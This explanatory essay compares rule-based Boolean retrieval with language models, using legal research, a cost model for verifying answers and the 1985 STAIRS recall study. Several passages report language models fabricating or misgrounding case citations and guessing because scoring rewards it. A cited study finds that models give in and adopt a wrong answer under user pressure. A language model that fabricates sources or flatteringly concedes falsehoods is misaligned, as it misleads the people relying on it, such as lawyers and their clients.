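# The Cost of Acting on Confident Errors: Opaque Learned Systems Compared with Rule-Based Retrieval

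## What is being compared

Two kinds of software can find a fact in a large body of text. Rule-based retrieval searches existing records by an explicit matching rule, as in a database lookup or a query built from AND, OR and NOT. An opaque learned system has makers who fitted its behaviour to data and users who cannot inspect how it turns input into output. The best-known example is the language model behind a chatbot. Both produce mistakes that look just like good results, but the mistakes are of different kinds, and acting on them has different consequences.

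A lawyer might want cases about a host's responsibility for drunk guests. *Boolean retrieval* (Manning, Raghavan and Schütze, 2009) gives a query for this need in the syntax of Westlaw, a commercial legal database: `host! /p (responsib! liab!) /p (intoxicat! drunk!) /p guest`. The exclamation mark stands for any ending, a space inside the brackets means OR, and `/p` requires the words to be in the same paragraph. Suppose a court held that a homeowner who kept pouring for inebriated visitors owed a duty of care to other drivers. If the opinion uses only that vocabulary, it contains none of the words in the query, and the search leaves it out. The lawyer gets a list of real cases with no sign that the most useful one is missing. The query can also return irrelevant cases. Because `host!` matches "hostile", the results could include a ruling on a hotel's liability for a drunk guest who turned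 hostile, but anyone who reads that ruling can see why it matched.

The lawyer could instead ask a language model the question in plain English. When the model gets it wrong, it may write a fluent paragraph that states a rule of law and cites an invented case, including a court and a year. Nothing on the screen distinguishes the invented case from a real one.

### From question to output

A Boolean search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. The program reads the whole collection once and builds an inverted index, which is a dictionary of every word with a "postings list" attached to each: the ID numbers of the documents that contain it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, build one for four tiny documents:

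1. Sweet sweet nurse! Love?
2. Sweet sorrow
3. How sweet is love?
4. Nurse!

The postings list for "sweet" is 1, 2, 3 and the list for "love" is 1, 3. To answer the query `sweet AND love`, the program moves a pointer down each list in parallel. Both pointers start at 1, so the program adds document 1 to the results and advances both, to 2 and 3. Because the lists are in numerical order, 2 cannot appear later in the list for "love", so the program advances that pointer to 3. Both pointers are then at 3, so it adds document 3 to the results and stops, having reached the end of both lists. For lists of lengths x and y, the work grows in proportion to x + y, which is why the method stays fast on very large collections. Indexes that also store the position of each word can handle conditions like Westlaw's `/p`.

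Anyone could follow this procedure with a pencil and reproduce its results, including its failures. A search for "affection" returns nothing, although two of the four documents mention love, because the index stores strings of letters without their meanings. The searcher has to guess which words the writer used, which researchers call the vocabulary mismatch problem.

A language model has no such list of documents to consult. It is a large neural network that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the step with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four candidates. The network produces a raw score u for each: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

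p(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

When the temperature, τ, is 1, the four probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token, "all", more likely still, raising its probability to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. A program that always took the most probable token would produce the same text from the same input, but that text tends to be bland and repetitive. Developers therefore usually have the program sample, so the same question can produce different answers.

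A language model can answer questions by predicting the next token because answers are probable continuations of questions. Jurafsky and Martin explain that after "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because its training text contains many questions followed by their answers. Developers strengthen this tendency by training the model further on hundreds of thousands of example questions and instructions.

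This loop has no step that looks anything up. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI tools for legal research, illustrates the consequence with the date of a court decision. Even when the training text holds little or nothing about an obscure case, the network still returns a probability for every token, so it produces a realistic-looking year by the same steps whether that year is right or wrong.

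Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the model answers. A retriever, which may be a keyword index or a learned system itself, selects the passages in a collection that best match the question. The program then puts those passages and the question into a single prompt, with an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question", and the model continues that prompt token by token. In what Jurafsky and Martin call agent-based RAG, the software also determines whether to search and in which collection, so a user may not know whether an answer rests on documents or on the model alone. ChatGPT added RAG in March 2024, according to an article in Communications of the ACM, and Gemini and Claude have since done the same.

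RAG can go wrong at either stage, or at both. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a RAG tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*. The case and its citation are real, but a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion, and hardly any later decision has cited it. The retriever had presumably matched on "Luther", and the model then wrote a sentence crediting the case to Wilgarten. A citation under a sentence does not prove that the sentence came from the source. Maarten de Rijke, a professor of information retrieval at the University of Amsterdam, told Communications of the ACM that models often write the text first and look for evidence afterwards.

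### Three differences

The Boolean search and the chatbot differ in three ways. People wrote the search engine's matching rule, whereas developers fitted the chatbot's behaviour to data. The search returns existing records, while the chatbot composes new text. The lawyer can inspect how the search produced its list but not how the chatbot produced its paragraph. Other systems combine these properties differently, which is easy to miss when a word like "AI" covers all of them.

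Early web search engines matched keywords, and in 1998 Google added PageRank, which scores a page by the links between pages. Search companies later added learned ranking. In one design that Jurafsky and Martin describe, developers train a neural network on passages labelled relevant or irrelevant, and the network then takes in a query and a passage together and returns a relevance score. Users cannot find out why a page ranked eleventh instead of first. A learned ranker can rank a good page too low or a bad one too high, but it cannot invent a page, because it only orders pages that people have already written.

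A welfare office might calculate housing benefit with forty lines of written rules, one of which wrongly treats a single back payment of wages as regular monthly income. A claimant gets a letter with a lower figure and no explanation of how it was calculated. The program uses no machine learning, and an official with access to the rules could find the fault in an afternoon, but the claimant has no more information for checking the result than the chatbot's user does. The program isn't doing retrieval either, because it calculates a new figure instead of looking one up in a record.

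| System | Rule or learned | What comes out | Can the person affected inspect the route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean search of case law | Explicit rule | Existing records | Yes |
| Web search with learned ranking | Learned | Existing records | The pages, but not the ranking |
| Hidden benefits calculation | Explicit rule | A new figure | No, though an official could |
| Chatbot | Learned | New text | No; with RAG, only the sources it shows |

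The two "No" entries in the table have different causes. The benefits office keeps its rules from the claimant, and publishing them would solve the problem. A language model would remain opaque even if its parameters, the numbers set during training, were published. A lawyer who read all 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B would be no closer to learning why the model had named a particular case.

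The web search and benefits office examples help separate the possible causes of harm. A lawyer who cites an invented case is harmed because the system composes text, and a learned ranker over real cases could not have invented one. The claimant at the benefits office is harmed by secrecy. If people lose more by trusting a chatbot than by trusting a Boolean search, that alone does not show that learning from data is to blame.

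### Names for the errors

A confident error is a wrong or incomplete output that carries no usable sign of doubt. Both of the lawyer's failures qualify. A footer warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is not a usable sign of doubt, because it also appears under the right answers.

A system makes an error of commission when it states something false, as in the paragraph about the nonexistent case. It makes an error of omission when it leaves out something relevant without saying so, as in the search that skipped the opinion about inebriated visitors. Boolean search tends towards omission and language models are notorious for commission, but learned and rule-based systems can both make either kind of error. A chatbot can summarise an area of law and skip the leading case, and the rule-based benefits letter states a false sum.

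Two ratios describe how well a search has done. Precision is the share of the records found that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant records that the search finds. Suppose the database holds 40 cases on hosts and drunk guests, and the lawyer's query returns 12 cases, 10 of them relevant. Precision is 10/12, or 83 percent, and recall is 10/40, or 25 percent. The lawyer can work out precision by reading the 12 cases, but recall depends on the 30 relevant cases that never appeared. A search can therefore look excellent while missing most of what matters. Blair and Maron (1985) tested this possibility in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, with lawyers and paralegals using an IBM product called STAIRS. Rewording the query to improve recall can lower precision. According to Manning and colleagues, joining terms with AND tends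 to give high precision and low recall, joining them with OR does the reverse, and a satisfactory middle is hard to find.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a system attaches "80 percent sure" to a hundred answers and about eighty of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. Good calibration would make wrong answers much less dangerous, because users would know which answers to check.

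Correctness and groundedness also differ. A statement is correct if it is true, and grounded if the source it cites supports it. Magesh and colleagues give the example of the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It is correct and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right. If it instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is still correct, but they call it "misgrounded" because the case doesn't support it. They call a statement with no citation "ungrounded". A grounded statement can also be incorrect. Lexis+ AI gave "undue burden" as the test for restrictions on abortion and linked to a real opinion that described the test, but the Supreme Court had overruled that test in 2022. Computer scientists often use "grounded" more narrowly, for text that keeps to the documents the retriever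 supplied, whether or not those documents are suitable.

From here on, "hallucination" means a model's false statement or its false claim that a source supports a statement. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a record, such as a court case or an article. Sellers of these tools have not always distinguished between the two. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues accept that claim only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents, a standard that the answer about Judge Wilgarten meets.

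### The parts of the cost

The most obvious harm from a confident error comes from acting on it. For example, the lawyer might advise a client to settle a claim that the missing opinion would have defeated, or file a brief that relies on an invented case and be held responsible by the judge.

Verification cost is the time, money and skill needed to establish whether an output is right. It arises even when the output is right, and it varies with the kind of error. A lawyer can expose a fabricated case simply by looking it up and failing to find it. A misgrounded citation takes longer to check because the case is real, and somebody has to read it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases for this reason. To check a Boolean search for omissions, the lawyer has to look for cases that are not on the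 list, with no obvious point at which to stop. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how often the output is wrong and how serious the consequences of an error would be. People misjudge this in both directions. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, as when a lawyer files a brief unread. Underreliance is rejecting an output that is right, as when a lawyer discards a sound answer because a chatbot wrote it and redoes a day's research.

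Once an error is discovered, someone may have to find its cause. A lawyer who learns of the missing opinion can compare it with the query and see within a minute that the court wrote "inebriated" where the query had `drunk!`. Asking a chatbot the same question again may produce a different answer, and neither answer comes with a record of why the model produced it.

The last item compared is the effort of repair, which means correcting the work and preventing the error from recurring. The lawyer can add `inebriat!`, `homeowner!` and `visitor!` to the query, but also needs to widen the terms for responsibility to find the missed opinion. The corrected query can then be saved for next time. The chatbot's user can strike the false case from the brief, but this doesn't change the parameters that produced it, so the next person to ask may get the same case.

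## When checking an answer pays

A chatbot has told the lawyer that homeowners who serve drunk guests owe a duty of care to other drivers, and it has cited a case. The lawyer can rely on the answer as it stands or check it first. Which is cheaper depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the answer is wrong
- L, the loss if the lawyer acts on a wrong answer
- c, the cost of a check
- d, the chance that the check catches an error, if there is one
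- r, the cost of redoing the work after catching an error

Accepting the answer costs pL on average. A lawyer who checks pays c every time. If the answer is wrong, the check either catches the error, which costs r, or misses it, which costs L just as before:

cost of accepting = pL

cost of checking = c + p[dr + (1 − d)L]

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that checking is cheaper when

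c < pd(L − r)

The right-hand side is the chance that the answer is wrong and the check catches it, multiplied by the money saved by catching it.

Suppose a check costs $10 and catches nine errors in ten, acting on a wrong answer costs $2,000, redoing the work after a caught error costs $30, and 5 percent of answers are wrong. These figures are invented but plausible for a small legal matter. Accepting answers unchecked costs an average of $100 per answer, while checking them costs about $21. Checking is cheaper unless the error rate is below about 0.6 percent, or one answer in 177. The table changes one figure at a time and keeps the error rate at 5 percent.

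| Case | Cost of accepting | Cost of checking | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $100.00 | $21.35 | 0.6% |
| The check catches only one error in ten | $100.00 | $100.15 | 5.1% |
| The lawyer bears only $200 of the loss | $10.00 | $12.35 | 6.5% |
| A mistake costs $50 in total | $2.50 | $11.60 | 56% |

When the lawyer bears $200 of the loss and the client bears the other $1,800, a lawyer who counts only their own costs will skip the check, even though checking would leave the two of them almost $79 better off in total.

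### Many answers at once

A brief might contain 50 citations, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. If one bad citation is enough to cause the $2,000 loss, filing the brief unchecked costs about $790 on average. Checking all 50 citations costs $500, plus about $111 for corrections and for errors that the checks miss. Checking still pays, but by a much smaller margin than for the single answer. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If bad citations tend to cluster in the same briefs, the chance that a brief contains at least one is below 39 percent.

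The lawyer may not have time to check every answer. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong and there is time for 20 checks, each of which catches any error it reaches. If the system's displayed confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, the lawyer can do no better than pick answers at random, and 20 checks will catch 2 errors on average. If the system flags 20 answers as doubtful and 8 of the errors are among them, checking those 20 catches all 8. Catching the six extra errors is worth $11,820 at the prices above, with no added checking cost.

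Good calibration does not guarantee this benefit. A system that marked all 100 answers "90 percent sure" would be perfectly calibrated, because 90 of them are right, but its ratings would not help the lawyer choose which ones to check. A system that showed 99 percent on 80 answers and 95 percent on the other 20 would be badly overconfident if 8 of those 20 were wrong, but the lawyer could still find most of the errors by checking those 20 first. The other 2 errors would be among the remaining 80 answers, an error rate of 2.5 percent. That is well above the break-even point, so a lawyer with more time should keep checking.

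Better systems can also lead people to check less. Experiments are needed to measure how much real users reduce their checking, but a calculation can show the effect. Suppose 10 percent of 1,000 answers are wrong, and users check 80 percent of the answers with a check that catches nine in ten errors. They catch 72 of the 100 errors and miss 28. A new model then cuts the error rate to 2 percent, and users respond by checking only 20 percent of answers. They now miss about 16 of the 20 errors. The error rate has fallen by 80 percent, but undetected errors have fallen by only 41 percent. If the new model had only halved the error rate and users had still cut their checking to 20 percent, undetected errors would have risen from 28 to 41.

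Checking less is sometimes the right choice. At the original 5 percent error rate, a user who checks all 1,000 answers misses 5 of the 50 errors. If the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, just below break-even, the cheapest policy is to stop checking, and all 5 errors get through. The user's average cost per answer drops from $21.35 to $10, entirely through less checking and less redone work. The number of undetected errors stays at 5, so a client harmed by them is no safer than before.

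### What a check involves

A lawyer who runs a Boolean search has to read the opinions it returns anyway, and reading an opinion shows whether it is relevant, so catching an irrelevant result takes almost no extra work. Checking a chatbot's paragraph takes more work because the lawyer must first trace each claim back to a source. A RAG tool that links to its sources removes that step, but the lawyer still has to read the sources and compare them with the claims.

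The search loses its advantage when the error is an omission, because someone who did not think of "inebriated" the first time may well miss it the second time. In the second row of the table, a $10 search catches one omission in ten, and checking costs slightly more than not checking.

The effort needed to check a claim also varies within the same answer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines verification cost as a property of the claim instead of the task. The paper illustrates this with logic puzzles in which a list of clues determines, for example, who owns which pet. One clue may be enough to refute "the Dane owns the dog", while another claim about the same puzzle may take sixteen clues combined to refute. A computer program found the smallest number of clues needed for each claim.

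The researchers then asked eight language models questions of several kinds and insisted on a wrong answer over three further messages. With extended reasoning switched off, the models adopted the wrong answer in 1.3 percent of conversations about facts that a single lookup would settle, 6.4 percent of those about puzzle claims that one clue could refute, and 29.7 percent of those about puzzle claims that took 4 to 16 clues to refute. The researchers paired each of these harder questions with an easy one about the same puzzle, with the same clues, so differences between puzzles cannot explain the gap. Most of the concessions came from models that could not solve the puzzle. Two models that the researchers retested with maximum reasoning never adopted the wrong answer on the harder questions.

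These percentages measure how models behave when checking is hard for them. People may behave differently, but the definition applies equally to them. The chatbot's answer about drunk guests might include the year of the decision, which the lawyer can confirm at a glance. It might also include a claim that most states follow the rule, which would take a fifty-state survey to confirm, or that no court has ever held otherwise, which would take an open-ended search. A single value of c doesn't reflect these differences, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to each claim separately, starting with those the client's decision depends on.

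The chance of catching an error depends on the error as well as the check. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the example of a faulty calculator that reports 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127. A quick check is to work out only the last digit, which should be 7 because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 = 7. The wrong answer 137 passes this check, but 138, which is about as far off, fails it. Similarly, looking up whether a case exists will expose nearly every fabricated case but no misgrounded citation. If a developer eliminates fabrications but not misgrounded citations, the error rate falls and the lookup becomes less useful.

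A check is also useless if nobody acts on the result. Kawada and Kellis found that, on one kind of logic task, language models went on to use 93 to 100 percent of the proposed answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check its own sources therefore cannot assume that the final draft reflects the results of the check.

### Why models guess

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if models answered "I don't know" whenever they were likely to be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers train and score models in ways that discourage that answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

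Their argument begins with the first stage of training, which fits the model to a huge body of text. Imagine a list of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and use the model to sort the list by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the list sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The first stage of training also tends to make δ small. So a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones will produce false ones, even if every statement in its training text was true.

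Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can reliably get them right only if they appear in its training text. A standard method, due to Alan Turing, uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because the training text repeats them many times.

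Later stages of training are supposed to reduce these errors, but many survive, which Kalai and colleagues blame on scoring. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini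 had slightly higher accuracy.

Searching for documents first does not remove the incentive. A RAG system that finds nothing useful still scores better, on average, by guessing.

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) from answering, which is positive only when q is greater than t. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, answering raises the expected score only when q is above 75 percent.

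Ordinary scoring, which has no penalty for wrong answers, suits only a user who loses no more from a wrong answer than from a blank. Suppose doing the research by hand costs the lawyer $30. An "I don't know" then costs $30, a right answer costs nothing, and a wrong answer accepted unchecked costs $2,000. Without checking, the lawyer is better off with an answer only if it has at least a 98.5 percent chance of being right. A lawyer who checks every answer can benefit from less reliable ones, down to about 91 percent. No single penalty would suit everyone, as Kalai and colleagues accept. They note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit.

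"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also describes a system that would never hallucinate. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and returns "I don't know" for everything else. This is in effect rule-based retrieval, and its drawback is that it leaves many questions unanswered. But users can see when it has no answer, whereas the lawyer's Boolean search gives no sign of what it has missed.

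### Would better scoring help?

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, maintains that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. These positions are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when a true answer exists. The difference between abstaining and answering falsely matters to a user, since a blank costs $30 in the example and a false answer can cost $2,000.

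A more practical objection is that benchmarks are only one source of the incentive to guess. Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If so, a model can get a higher reward for making up a plausible answer than for answering "I don't know", and new benchmark rules would not change that.

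Kalai and colleagues tested their remedy on four leading models from 2025. They first tried to reduce errors simply by having each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers on SimpleQA from about 44 percent to 14 percent, but right answers also fell, from 49 percent to 42 percent, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the change. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the same technique improved all four models' scores at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.) This supports the claim that ordinary scoring discourages a useful fix.

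The four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but this does not show that models can follow a stated rule well. Without the double-answer technique, all four would have scored better at penalties of 3 and 9 points by refusing every question.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found a worse result in smaller models. Moon tested twelve versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent when the stated threshold was 75 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The abstention rate therefore depended on the wording and hardly at all on the stakes. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that their answers were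 right, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold, they scored 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Training under a penalty may work better than describing one in a prompt. Moon cites earlier experiments in which researchers trained a separate model for each penalty, and these models did well when the penalty was high. A single model trained to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt did so only weakly. The scoring used in training therefore seems to affect how often models guess, but it is much less clear that one model can learn to suit users who need different levels of caution, such as a student with a quiz and a lawyer with a brief.

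Even a model that followed such rules perfectly would need to be given the stakes, and Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state them. *I-CALM* (2026), by Zong and colleagues, moves the rules from the benchmark to the prompt at the time of use. Whoever deploys the chatbot can then set the payoffs, but has to estimate L for the user.

### When users do not know p

The formula assumes the lawyer knows how often answers are wrong, but the lawyer may have only a benchmark score for other people's questions and a vague memory of past results. The theory about rare facts offers some guidance, since a widely repeated fact should be safer than one from a single obituary. But it fails for book and article references. Models often invent these, even though authors repeat the real ones on web pages and in CVs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are simply worse than databases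 at storing titles.

Personal experience is a poor guide to the error rate too. At a 5 percent error rate, there is a 36 percent chance that 20 answers will all be right, so many users will see a perfect record from a system they ought to check. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below break-even, the lawyer would need to check about 530 answers and find no mistakes, which would cost $5,300 at $10 per check.

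The lawyer doesn't need a precise error rate. Someone who believes the rate is 0.5 percent when it is really 5 percent will skip the checks and lose almost $79 per answer, while someone who makes the opposite mistake will check unnecessarily and lose about $1. When a wrong answer is this expensive and a good check this cheap, checking by default is sensible. For the $50 mistake in the table, it makes sense to skip the check unless there is strong reason to suspect an error.

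The formula also leaves out the cost of rejecting right answers. If 5 percent of right answers fail the check and the lawyer redoes the work each time, the cost of checking rises by about $1.40. The increase hardly matters here, but it would if redoing the work took a week.

Quick automated checks might tell users which answers deserve attention, but they have to work on the questions users ask. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct, and used its probability of "yes" to decide whether to accept the answer. After Moon adjusted these probabilities using answers already marked right or wrong, the method beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 50 percent. But when Moon made the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the method did worse at a threshold of 75 percent than offering the models the option to abstain.

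*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) proposes a method that keeps adjusting as the questions change. A cheap check gives each answer a score. The program accepts answers with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends the rest for an expensive check that determines whether they are accepted. It also sends a small random sample of the accepted and rejected answers for the expensive check. Without that sample, the program could not detect that it had become too lenient, because the answers it accepted would never be checked again.

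The lawyer is in the same position. Someone who checks only suspicious-looking answers learns nothing about the error rate among the rest. Checking a random one in twenty of the rest would add 50 cents to the average cost of an answer. Over 1,000 answers, those 50 checks would probably reveal the problem if the error rate were 5 percent, but they are far too few to show that the rate is below 0.6 percent.

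## How much rule-based searches miss

A lawyer who runs a Boolean search is even less likely to learn its error rate from experience, because its worst errors are relevant documents that it never returns. Somebody has to look for them separately, as Blair and Maron did in their 1985 test of STAIRS, IBM's full-text search program. The test took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

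### The STAIRS test

The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, which a company had assembled to defend itself in a lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) identifies the case as a $237 million claim over the construction of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system.

The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the program turned each request into Boolean queries and sent the lawyer copies of the documents they found. The lawyer rated each document vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching as often as needed. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. Every search took more than one query, and many went through ten or more revisions.

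The lawyers had decided in advance that they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents on each issue, and all of the vital ones. When they approved a search, they believed they had met the 75 percent target.

Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Average precision was 79 percent and average recall was 20 percent. Only one of the 40 searches reached 75 percent recall. In nine searches every document retrieved was relevant, but those searches found only 3 to 19 percent of the relevant documents.

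These figures count marginally relevant documents as relevant. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, reports that recall for vital documents alone was 48 percent, give or take about 15 points. The program therefore did better on vital documents, but the lawyers still missed about half of them.

### Counting documents that nobody found

To calculate recall, the researchers needed to know how many relevant documents each search had missed. Reading all 40,000 documents for every request was impractical, and a simple random sample would have been almost useless because relevant documents were so rare. Most requests had between 100 and 200 of them. If a request had 150 and the search found 30, the other 120 would make up 0.3 percent of the remaining collection. A random sample of 500 would then contain an average of 1.5 missed documents and have about a 22 percent chance of containing none.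 When the researchers sampled the whole collection at random as a control, they found no missed documents.

The researchers therefore sampled where missed documents were most likely to be. If the lawyers' query was `A AND B AND C AND D`, they looked at documents containing A, B and C but not D, then at those containing A, B and D but not C, and so on through every combination of three, two or one of the terms. A query with n terms gives 2ⁿ − 2 such sets, or 14 for a query with four terms. The sets do not overlap, and none contains a document the original query retrieved. The researchers also added synonyms for the terms.

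Researchers drew random samples from sets of documents that the lawyers' searches had missed. The lawyers rated the samples for relevance without knowing that their searches had missed them. If 12 of 100 sampled documents were relevant and the set held 500, it would contain about 60 relevant documents. A search that had found 30 other relevant documents would then have a recall of 30/90, or 33 percent.

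Apart from sampling error, this method gives an upper limit on recall because it leaves out relevant documents outside the sampled sets, such as a memo that contains none of the query terms or their synonyms. Another 60 such documents would lower recall in the example to 20 percent. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the missed documents, so true recall in their test may have been well below 20 percent.

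The result also depends on the lawyers' judgement of relevance. To test its consistency, the researchers sent them some of the same documents again weeks later. A few ratings changed by a category, for example from vital to satisfactory, but no document moved between relevant and irrelevant.

### The words that searchers did not foresee

One request was for everything about an accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with several names. Blair and Maron later found relevant documents that called the accident an "event", an "incident", a "problem" or a "difficulty", often without any of the names. Critics wrote "accident", while people who might have been to blame preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting began with "We all know why we're here". Other documents described conditions before the accident, so they could not have mentioned it.

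Technical terms were just as hard to predict. Documents about "trap correction" also called it the "wire warp" and the "shunt correction system". Its inventor, Coxwell, called it the "Roman circle method", and reports of tests in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours searching for these variants and stopped only because they ran out of time. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers found 26 more that led to relevant documents. Misspellings such as "guage" and "correspondance" hid other relevant documents.

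A searcher could try to cover more of these possibilities with broader queries, but some single words retrieved over 10,000 documents. The usual remedy was to add terms with AND, which lowers recall. For a query with two terms to find a relevant document, the searcher has to think of both words and the document has to contain both. Blair and Maron give an example:

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

The first two figures are the chance that the searcher uses the first word and the chance that the document contains it. The other two are the same chances for the second word. The search has about a 13 percent chance of finding the document. With five terms and a chance of 0.7 at every step, the chance of finding it is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 percent. Adding a term with AND can never raise a query's recall, but the real decline is probably less steep than this calculation suggests, because it assumes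 that the chances are independent and related words tend to occur together. Searchers can also combine the results of several queries.

Neither a thesaurus nor having a lawyer run the searches clearly improved recall. An engineer had spent 18 months building the thesaurus, at a cost of about $150,000, but Blair reports that it found no relevant documents that ordinary searching had missed. It linked engineering terms, while the lawyers needed the different ways people had discussed the legal issues. When a lawyer ran the searches for five of the requests, average recall was 15 percent, compared with 11 percent for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

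Some misses may have been due to missing text rather than unexpected words. The collection was described as "full text", but staff had entered only selected portions of the documents, a little over 100,000 pages according to Blair. If a memo used the word "accident" only on a page that staff had not entered, a search for that word would have missed it.

### Why the lawyers were satisfied

The lawyers saw only what the searches retrieved, and about four in five of those documents were relevant. Don Swanson, an early researcher on text searching, had described in 1960 how finding plenty of material on a subject creates the illusion that little remains hidden, which he called the "fallacy of abundance."

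Blair tested whether the lawyers had mistaken precision for recall and found that this explanation did not fit well. The lawyers sometimes asked for more searching even when every document in the first batch was relevant. In other cases, precision fell sharply as the search went on, yet they eventually said they were satisfied. They knew that a good first batch could be incomplete, but they had no way to tell how much was missing.

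The two lawyers and two paralegals missed relevant documents even though they had spent a year selecting the collection and so had seen every document in it at least once. They remembered the gist of many documents but not the exact words, which a Boolean query requires. Sometimes they recalled that there were more relevant documents than they had found, so they kept searching. By the time they stopped, they always believed they had found 75 percent of the relevant documents.

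The plaintiff could not tell what share of the relevant documents the searches had found either. According to Blair, the company convinced the plaintiff that it had better control of the relevant information, which was one reason the plaintiff settled. The settlement came before the test, so the test measured how many documents such searches missed but not how missing them would have affected the case in court.

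### The dispute over the result

Blair and Maron concluded that full-text search was a poor way to find documents by subject in a large collection, and argued that indexing documents by hand was a better investment. Salton, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986) that they had not compared the two methods. He accepted the 20 percent figure but maintained that it was typical of working systems and even good for searches with such high precision.

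His main evidence came from Medlars, the medical literature service of the US National Library of Medicine, where experts assigned subject terms to each article by hand. He also cited a NASA test that compared searches of titles and abstracts with searches of hand-assigned terms.

| Test | What the search matched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRS | Words in the documents | 20% | 79% |
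| Medlars, narrow searches | Hand-assigned terms | 19% | 80% |
| Medlars, average | Hand-assigned terms | 58% | 50% |
| Medlars, broad searches | Hand-assigned terms | 89% | 20% |
| NASA | Words in titles and abstracts | 78% | 63% |
| NASA | Hand-assigned terms | 56% | 74% |

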